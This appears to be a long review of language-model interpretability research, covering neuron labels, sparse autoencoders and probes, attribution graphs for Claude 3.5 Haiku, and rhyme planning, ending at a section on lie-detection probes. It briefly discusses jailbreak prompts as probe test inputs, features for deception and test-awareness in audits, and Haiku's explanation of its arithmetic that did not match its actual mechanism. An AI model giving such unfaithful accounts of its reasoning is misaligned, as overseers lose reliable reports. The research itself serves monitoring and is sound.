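Shone and Dunlap tested two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that the same pattern might mean different things in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. The second was that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that this was true, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still see how the model recalls it.

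Neurons also work well as parts of circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by their estimated effect on a model's output and measured how many they needed to account for a behaviour. They found that circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Researchers had turned to autoencoders partly because they expected neuron circuits to be far too large. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to a singular or plural subject. A small circuit is easier to study, but its neurons may still have more than one meaning each.

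In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers used neurons for practical tasks. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The labels were therefore accurate enough to be useful, even where incomplete.

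### How well the new labels predict

Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay in November with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the description predict whether a passage will activate the neuron? | A judge model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text |
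| Can values guessed from the description replace the real ones? | When the neuron was strongly active, they undid 73% of the damage from removing it, out of the most that could be undone |
| Can an AI write text that activates the neuron? | Some texts activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

The second test is the most informative. It measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model gets from the neuron. Most of the 2023 labels failed to do this when Huang and colleagues intervened. The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge with the vague description "American places" could tell passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as a judge with the right description. Passages about Utah would reveal the difference, since only the vague description fits them.

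Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's strong activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them, instead of asking whether the neuron has one meaning. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The Colorado neuron in their study has a second, rare mode for tornadoes. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, so they partly agree with Nanda.

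Their model may be an easier case than most because it is a mixture of experts, which has many groups of neurons and uses only a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well probes could detect a concept when they could read only a few neurons. By this measure, neurons in mixture-of-experts models were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and the difference grew when the model used a smaller share of its experts. Cammarata, however, found the two kinds of model roughly similar.

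### What a good label leaves out

The descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers, and the model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little on average, but a rare behaviour could still depend on them. If removing them raised the loss from 1 to 10 on one token in every 100,000, the average loss would rise by only 0.00009.

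Labels also depend on the text used to find them. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which a neuron's explanation changed when researchers switched datasets. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the new descriptions would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation would be most useful in these cases, because people can't easily guess what the model will do. testingthewaters also suggests comparing predictions based on the explanation with those of someone who has only read the prompt. A label such as "Titanic" might add little for a prompt that is obviously about the *Titanic*.

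Two features with nearly the same label can also behave differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work on features that respond most strongly to similar text but have different effects when researchers use them to steer a model. A label based only on that text cannot show this difference, but a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether steering with it will work.

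More broadly, Nanda worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, Hindustan Times reports. Even correct labels for every neuron wouldn't show what the neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a harmful plan when it is active alongside one for socks.

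## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a model's concepts

To separate the concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic used SAEs to extract millions of features from a commercial model. In later studies, simpler methods usually outperformed SAEs when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

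### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one value for each feature in the dictionary:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc).

W_enc holds a list of weights for each feature, b_enc holds an offset for each feature, and f turns negative values into zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding up the results:

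x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and b_dec is a fixed list added at the end. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z_1| + |z_2| + …).

The squared difference between x and x̂ measures the reconstruction error. The other term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the features' values and so pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

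Suppose the feature for French text again has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that its encoder weights are the same two numbers, its offset is −1 and λ = 0.1. For the French news report with the activation (3, 4), the encoder gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4. If no other feature is active and b_dec is zero, the decoder returns 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). The squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the loss is 1.4. With an offset of 0, the feature's value would be 5 and the reconstruction would be exact, so the loss would be just the penalty, 0.5. Training would therefore move the offset towards 0.

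In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) worked with activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their dictionaries had 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Some newer designs replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. After training, researchers label the features in the same way as they label neurons.

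### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer language model. Many features each responded to one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or legal text. The median feature scored 12 on the 14-point scale where the median neuron had scored 0. A separate team reported similar success in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

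In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to the altered model, which it called Golden Gate Claude, for a day. The model brought up the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

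Other features responded to flattery, deception and errors in code, which raised hopes that SAEs could make models safer. The bridge experiment showed that one feature strongly affects what the model writes. It did not show how reliable the other features were, or whether a method that used less computation would have found the same direction.

### Comparing SAEs with ordinary probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released a large public collection of SAEs, tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They compared ordinary probes, which read the whole activation, with probes that read only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

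The test prompts used different jailbreaks from the training prompts. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the test prompts.

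A probe that read a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that read about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. When Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.05, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

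These results don't show whether the SAE missed a concept that the model has, or whether "harmful intent" is a blend of many concepts that an ordinary probe can combine. Either way, the SAE performed worse than the probe on this task. Because of these results and similar ones from other teams, the group made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it.

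In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, including recognising front-page headlines and identifying basketball players. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was the best option on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

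On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French. A reader could not have predicted this drop from the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms".

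How well SAE probes appear to perform also depends on what they are compared with. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in the prompt, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could do the same. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

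### Comparing SAEs with prompts

Golden Gate Claude made steering look like a natural use for SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of getting a model to bring up a chosen concept, using 500 concepts for each of four model layers. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero, as when a reply praises the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

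They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The simplest alternative to SAEs is the difference in means, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
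| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so inaccurate feature labels caused much of its poor result. But choosing features this way didn't improve steering, and a classifier that only counts words detected the concepts almost as well.

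Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that better labels can also help with steering. They matched SAE features to the tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but less well than a prompt. Some SAE features therefore steer well, but the result is weak evidence about typical features, because the researchers kept only the best matches and filtered them for signs of a strong effect on the output. They describe steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful for checking a label than for a product.

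SAEs have beaten simpler methods in a few cases. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one in which labelled examples were scarce, and removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches. Smith and colleagues consider most such successes niche or contrived.

### Why the dictionary may not match the model

An SAE can reach a low loss with features that don't correspond to the concepts the model uses. Suppose a French recipe has the activation (7, 1), which is 5 times the French direction (0.6, 0.8) plus 5 times the food direction (0.8, −0.6). Using both features gives a penalty of 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1. A single "French recipe" feature with the direction (0.99, 0.14) needs a value of about 7.07, which gives a penalty of 0.1 × 7.07 ≈ 0.71. Both options reconstruct the activation almost exactly, so training favours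 the single feature if the dictionary has room for it. The French feature may then stay at zero on the recipe, even though the text is in French.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) used spelling, where the right answers are known, to study a problem it calls feature absorption. A feature for words that start with L might ignore "lion", for example, because a separate "lion" feature already carries the information about its first letter. A related problem is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) becomes several in a larger one, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l. To detect splitting, the researchers trained classifiers on one SAE feature, then two, and checked whether the second feature helped. It greatly improved the classifier for L but hardly changed the one for N.

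Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Absorption matters for safety because an alarm based on a general "deception" feature could miss a type of deception that has its own feature. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a large one. Smith and colleagues think this design has substantially reduced absorption.

The dictionary also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. They conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete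 list of what the model uses. A feature missing from one dictionary may appear in another, so a single run cannot show that a model lacks a concept.

The results also depend on the data. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat data, but it did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

Even the form of the dictionary could be wrong for some concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, much as small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers. An SAE has to represent a circle with several separate directions, and its dictionary doesn't record that they belong together. To find the circles, the researchers had to search the dictionary for groups of related features.

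### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. A language model labelled the features and tested how well the labels predicted when each feature was active. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. As with the probes on randomised copies of BERT, the features may reflect differences already present in the words. A high labelling score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reveals something the model learned.

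Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one version, each direction started out random and could turn by at most about 37° during training. These SAEs scored 0.88 for the accuracy of their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

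A turn of 37° leaves considerable room for learning, though, so these directions were no longer random. SAEs whose directions stayed fixed scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on the fact-changing test and reconstructed 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. Yet they still matched fully trained SAEs in some tests of how well a single feature detects a concept. With more than 70,000 directions, some will match almost any concept by chance.

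To test how many real features an SAE recovers, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, so an SAE could easily miss a dangerous behaviour that seldom occurs.

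### An audit of the standard benchmark

Researchers usually compare SAE designs with a set of tests introduced by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. In May 2026, one of the benchmark's authors, David Chanin, published an audit of six of its tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rescored the same SAE with different random seeds, followed the scores of SAEs during training, and scored SAEs on artificial data whose 16,384 true features were known. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests:

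- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is a man. It removes the SAE features associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** trains a probe for each of several categories, such as professions. It removes the SAE features that matter most to one probe and checks whether this damages that probe more than the others.

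When these tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training made them worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features of the artificial data. On spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation was also very noisy at some settings. When it removed 50 features, one SAE's score averaged 0.094 over five runs, but the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably.

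The best test was based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between runs, but it was still poor at separating similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design and took 34 measurements of each. Only seven of these measurements could distinguish real differences between the variants from chance, and four of the seven measured only reconstruction. Most progress on SAEs comes from small comparisons of this kind, so some published improvements may be noise. The audit makes claims that SAEs are improving harder to trust, but it doesn't show that SAEs are useless.

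### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Probes, difference in means and prompts all require someone to name the concept first. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues whose title gives the main defence of SAEs, that researchers should use them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. For example, someone could run an SAE over thousands of headlines, look for features that are more active in the popular ones, and test the resulting idea with an ordinary experiment. A feature that suggests a good experiment is useful even if the next SAE someone trains doesn't learn it.

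Both large probing studies made discoveries like this. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe generalise.

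Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with a standard grammar dataset. In those cases, the feature was often right. Three language models, by majority vote, rejected about 25% of the dataset's labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe revealed the same labelling problem, although the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. It is therefore uncertain how many such discoveries require an SAE. An SAE does offer many separate features to inspect, whereas an ordinary probe finds one broad direction at a time.

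Developers still use SAEs for this kind of exploration, including in audits. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its researchers typically start with transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important active features, such as ones for distress or for noticing a test. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour arises. Finding the important features is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, many of which concern only syntax or word choice.

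One remedy is to average the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features in an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A language model given only a message's features could pick the message out of a group of ten 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the ordinary one. Still, it chose the averaged features as the better full description of the message 77% of the time.

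When several features seem relevant to a behaviour, researchers still need to find out which one affects it. Anthropic studied this in May 2026 with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Two features seemed to represent green, and both were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect because it concerned the colour codes used in web pages.

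The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. That is still far from perfect, so researchers have to steer with each candidate to find out what it does.

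## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer

A dictionary of features can show which concepts are active while a model processes a prompt, but not how one leads to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that links features into an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

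### From a prompt to a graph

An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, so its features describe what the model represents at one point. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict what a layer's neurons will output from what they receive, which means its features can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the neurons in layer L is

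ŷ_L = W_{1→L} z_1 + W_{2→L} z_2 + … + W_{L→L} z_L,

where z_k lists the values of the features that read from layer k, and W_{k→L} holds the patterns that those features write to layer L. As with an SAE, training balances accuracy against a penalty for using many features. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

The replacement model uses transcoder features in place of all the original neurons but keeps the original attention heads. Its errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. These cases were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original gave the right token with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's transcoder was less accurate than the research model's, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%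 compared with 11.5%.

To study one prompt, researchers add an error term wherever the features miss part of the neurons' output. If the neurons add 5 in some direction and the features add 4.3, the error term adds 0.7. The researchers also freeze each head's attention shares at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms would correct any mismatch, however bad the transcoder was.

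With these parts fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The link from one feature to another has the strength

A = a × w,

where a is the first feature's value and w is the weight that connects the two on this prompt. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a "Texas" feature has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes 0.8, the total is 4, and "Texas" accounts for half of it.

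Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so an algorithm prunes the parts that have little influence on the output. It typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The graph for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

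### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92, which gives the rough size of the answer. In the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5, which gives the last digit. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

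Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got its answer. Haiku said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. When they traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to the method it uses.

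To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The school method could also produce 98, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 too. Two other results are better evidence for parallel paths. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should make Haiku add 6 to 6 in the last place and answer 92, but it answered 91.

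Arithmetic is unusually easy to study because researchers can record a feature's value on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at ordinary text instead, they made many labelling mistakes. For example, they mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers can't check a feature for something like refusal against every possible input.

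### The planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

To test whether Haiku used these features, the researchers suppressed those for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and added one for "green", which changed the probability of the final word. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. Suppressing only "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line, so that the line led naturally to "habit". The researchers call this mechanism planning because the later word influences the words that lead up to it.

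In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

### How strong the checks are

Some interventions are almost certain to agree with the graph, because researchers suppress a feature by fixing the neurons' outputs up to a chosen layer, and a direct link in the graph is calculated from the same weights. If the graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C, researchers learn little from seeing B drop when they suppress A. To test the graph, they need to check whether C drops or the model's answer changes.

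Lindsey and colleagues also had some freedom in how they intervened. They often had to set features to negative values, not just zero, to change the answer, and they usually reported the choice of layers that gave the largest effect. But they fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring the results, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

Ameisen and colleagues ran broader tests on the research model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same change to the original model and to its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 where 1 is perfect, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps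 than for a long chain of steps.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement of usefulness, not a measured accuracy rate. The published examples come from the successes, and even in these, the researchers say the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What a graph can hide

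With attention frozen, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows Haiku taking the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

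Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find what triggered the refusal. The transcoder is likely to do badly on unusual inputs like this.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The completeness score (unrelated to the completeness test for GPT-2's name circuit) is the average share of a step's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, weighted by the step's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In a chain of three steps that each get 20% of their input from errors, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. One example graph from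 the research model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

The difference between the replacement score and completeness matters when a model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact at a time in a language model, then built graphs with a transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. The old transcoder therefore missed what the edit had changed, and the error terms made up for it. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not fix this.

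A graph can also be wrong even where there are no errors. Suppose a network uses signal A to produce B in one layer, then uses B to produce C in the next. A cross-layer feature can read A and write both B and C. The graph then links A to both B and C but doesn't link B to C, so it wrongly predicts that removing B would leave C unchanged. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small logical network whose true steps were known, and shows that the penalty for using many features can encourage it. It also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders can suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

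Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case. When the prompt asked which country Copenhagen is in, single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but it hides any steps in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforced each other.

### From one prompt to the next

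Each graph describes one prompt, and some of its parts generalize to other prompts better than others. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959, Haiku has to predict the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku reuses part of its addition circuit in text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

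Other features are narrower than their labels suggest, because feature splitting affects transcoders as well as SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". Such splitting makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

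Researchers deal with this by grouping features by hand, according to what they want to explain. Three features for "digital" can form one group on a prompt about an acronym, where only the letter D matters, but might need to be separated on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, and none covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the manual work. Automation would make the choices more consistent, but someone would still have to check that the groups are right.

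### Looking for planned rhymes in other models

Outside researchers can't repeat the rhyme experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model or its transcoder. Several teams have instead looked for planning in open models.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built graphs for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Its graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an", and suppressing such features made the right article less likely.

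The larger Qwen3 models also carried a rhyme forward. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the second line took the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the models normally rhymed about 60% of the time. To test whether the rest of the second line had prepared for the new rhyme, they removed its last word and asked the model to finish the line while still steering the model towards that rhyme. The model succeeded no more often than when it finished the original line. Qwen3 therefore mostly did not work backwards from the rhyme in the way Lindsey and colleagues had seen Haiku do.

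Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and activation patching, which need no transcoder. In the largest models of all three families they tested, a probe could identify the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Five attention heads moved most of it there.

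Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a word's feature at the line break of a poem made that word start the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end of that line. Because no tool could build graphs with these transcoders, Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, and these may not have been the features involved in planning. Patching the whole activation, which doesn't require choosing features, also had almost no effect on the rhyme.

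| Model | Intervention | Lines that ended with the new word or rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Patching the line break at the most effective layer | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Patching the line break at any single layer | Close to 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Patching the line break at every layer | 0.9%, compared with 0.3% without patching |

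The interventions differ, so the percentages can't be compared directly. But the Gemma-3-27B result, obtained without transcoders, shows that a line break can control a rhyme in a model other than Haiku. The other results show that language models do not in general plan rhymes at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B.

Jacopin also found that small choices can greatly change the apparent result. In one Qwen3 model, pushing one feature for a rhyme multiplied the target word's probability by 3.5, while pushing a different feature for the same rhyme multiplied it by 33,860. Even then, the probability was only 0.9%, so the effect was much less impressive than the larger multiple suggests. Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they pushed the features in their test of different positions, which makes the results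 harder to compare.

### Improving the replacement model

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a GPT-2 task whose mechanism was already known, giving a later year than the one in the prompt. The results broadly supported the method, but hinted that transcoders may divide up the computation differently from the model. Arora and colleagues reproduced one of the Haiku case studies in another model using circuits made directly of neurons, so at least some of the findings don't depend on a transcoder's features.

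Newer transcoders rely somewhat less on error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers while keeping the total fixed. On 100 prompts, this method had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 when each layer had a fixed number. Completeness rose only from 0.894 to 0.902.

A replacement model can agree with the original much more often than the 50% reported in 2025. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for the smallest Qwen3 model matched the original's most likely token 98.7% of the time. The study used its own task prompts, whereas Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out easy cases, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much transcoders have improved.

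Better transcoders for neurons won't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now hosts a tool from the OpenMOSS group that adds attention to the graphs. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a successful graph of this kind would have to show that the earlier "Aunt" causes the head to attend to "Sally".

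## Probes that try to detect lying

A lie-detection probe uses a model's activations to estimate whether a reply is a lie. The same probe can catch nearly every lie in one test and none in another.

### Training a probe and setting its threshold

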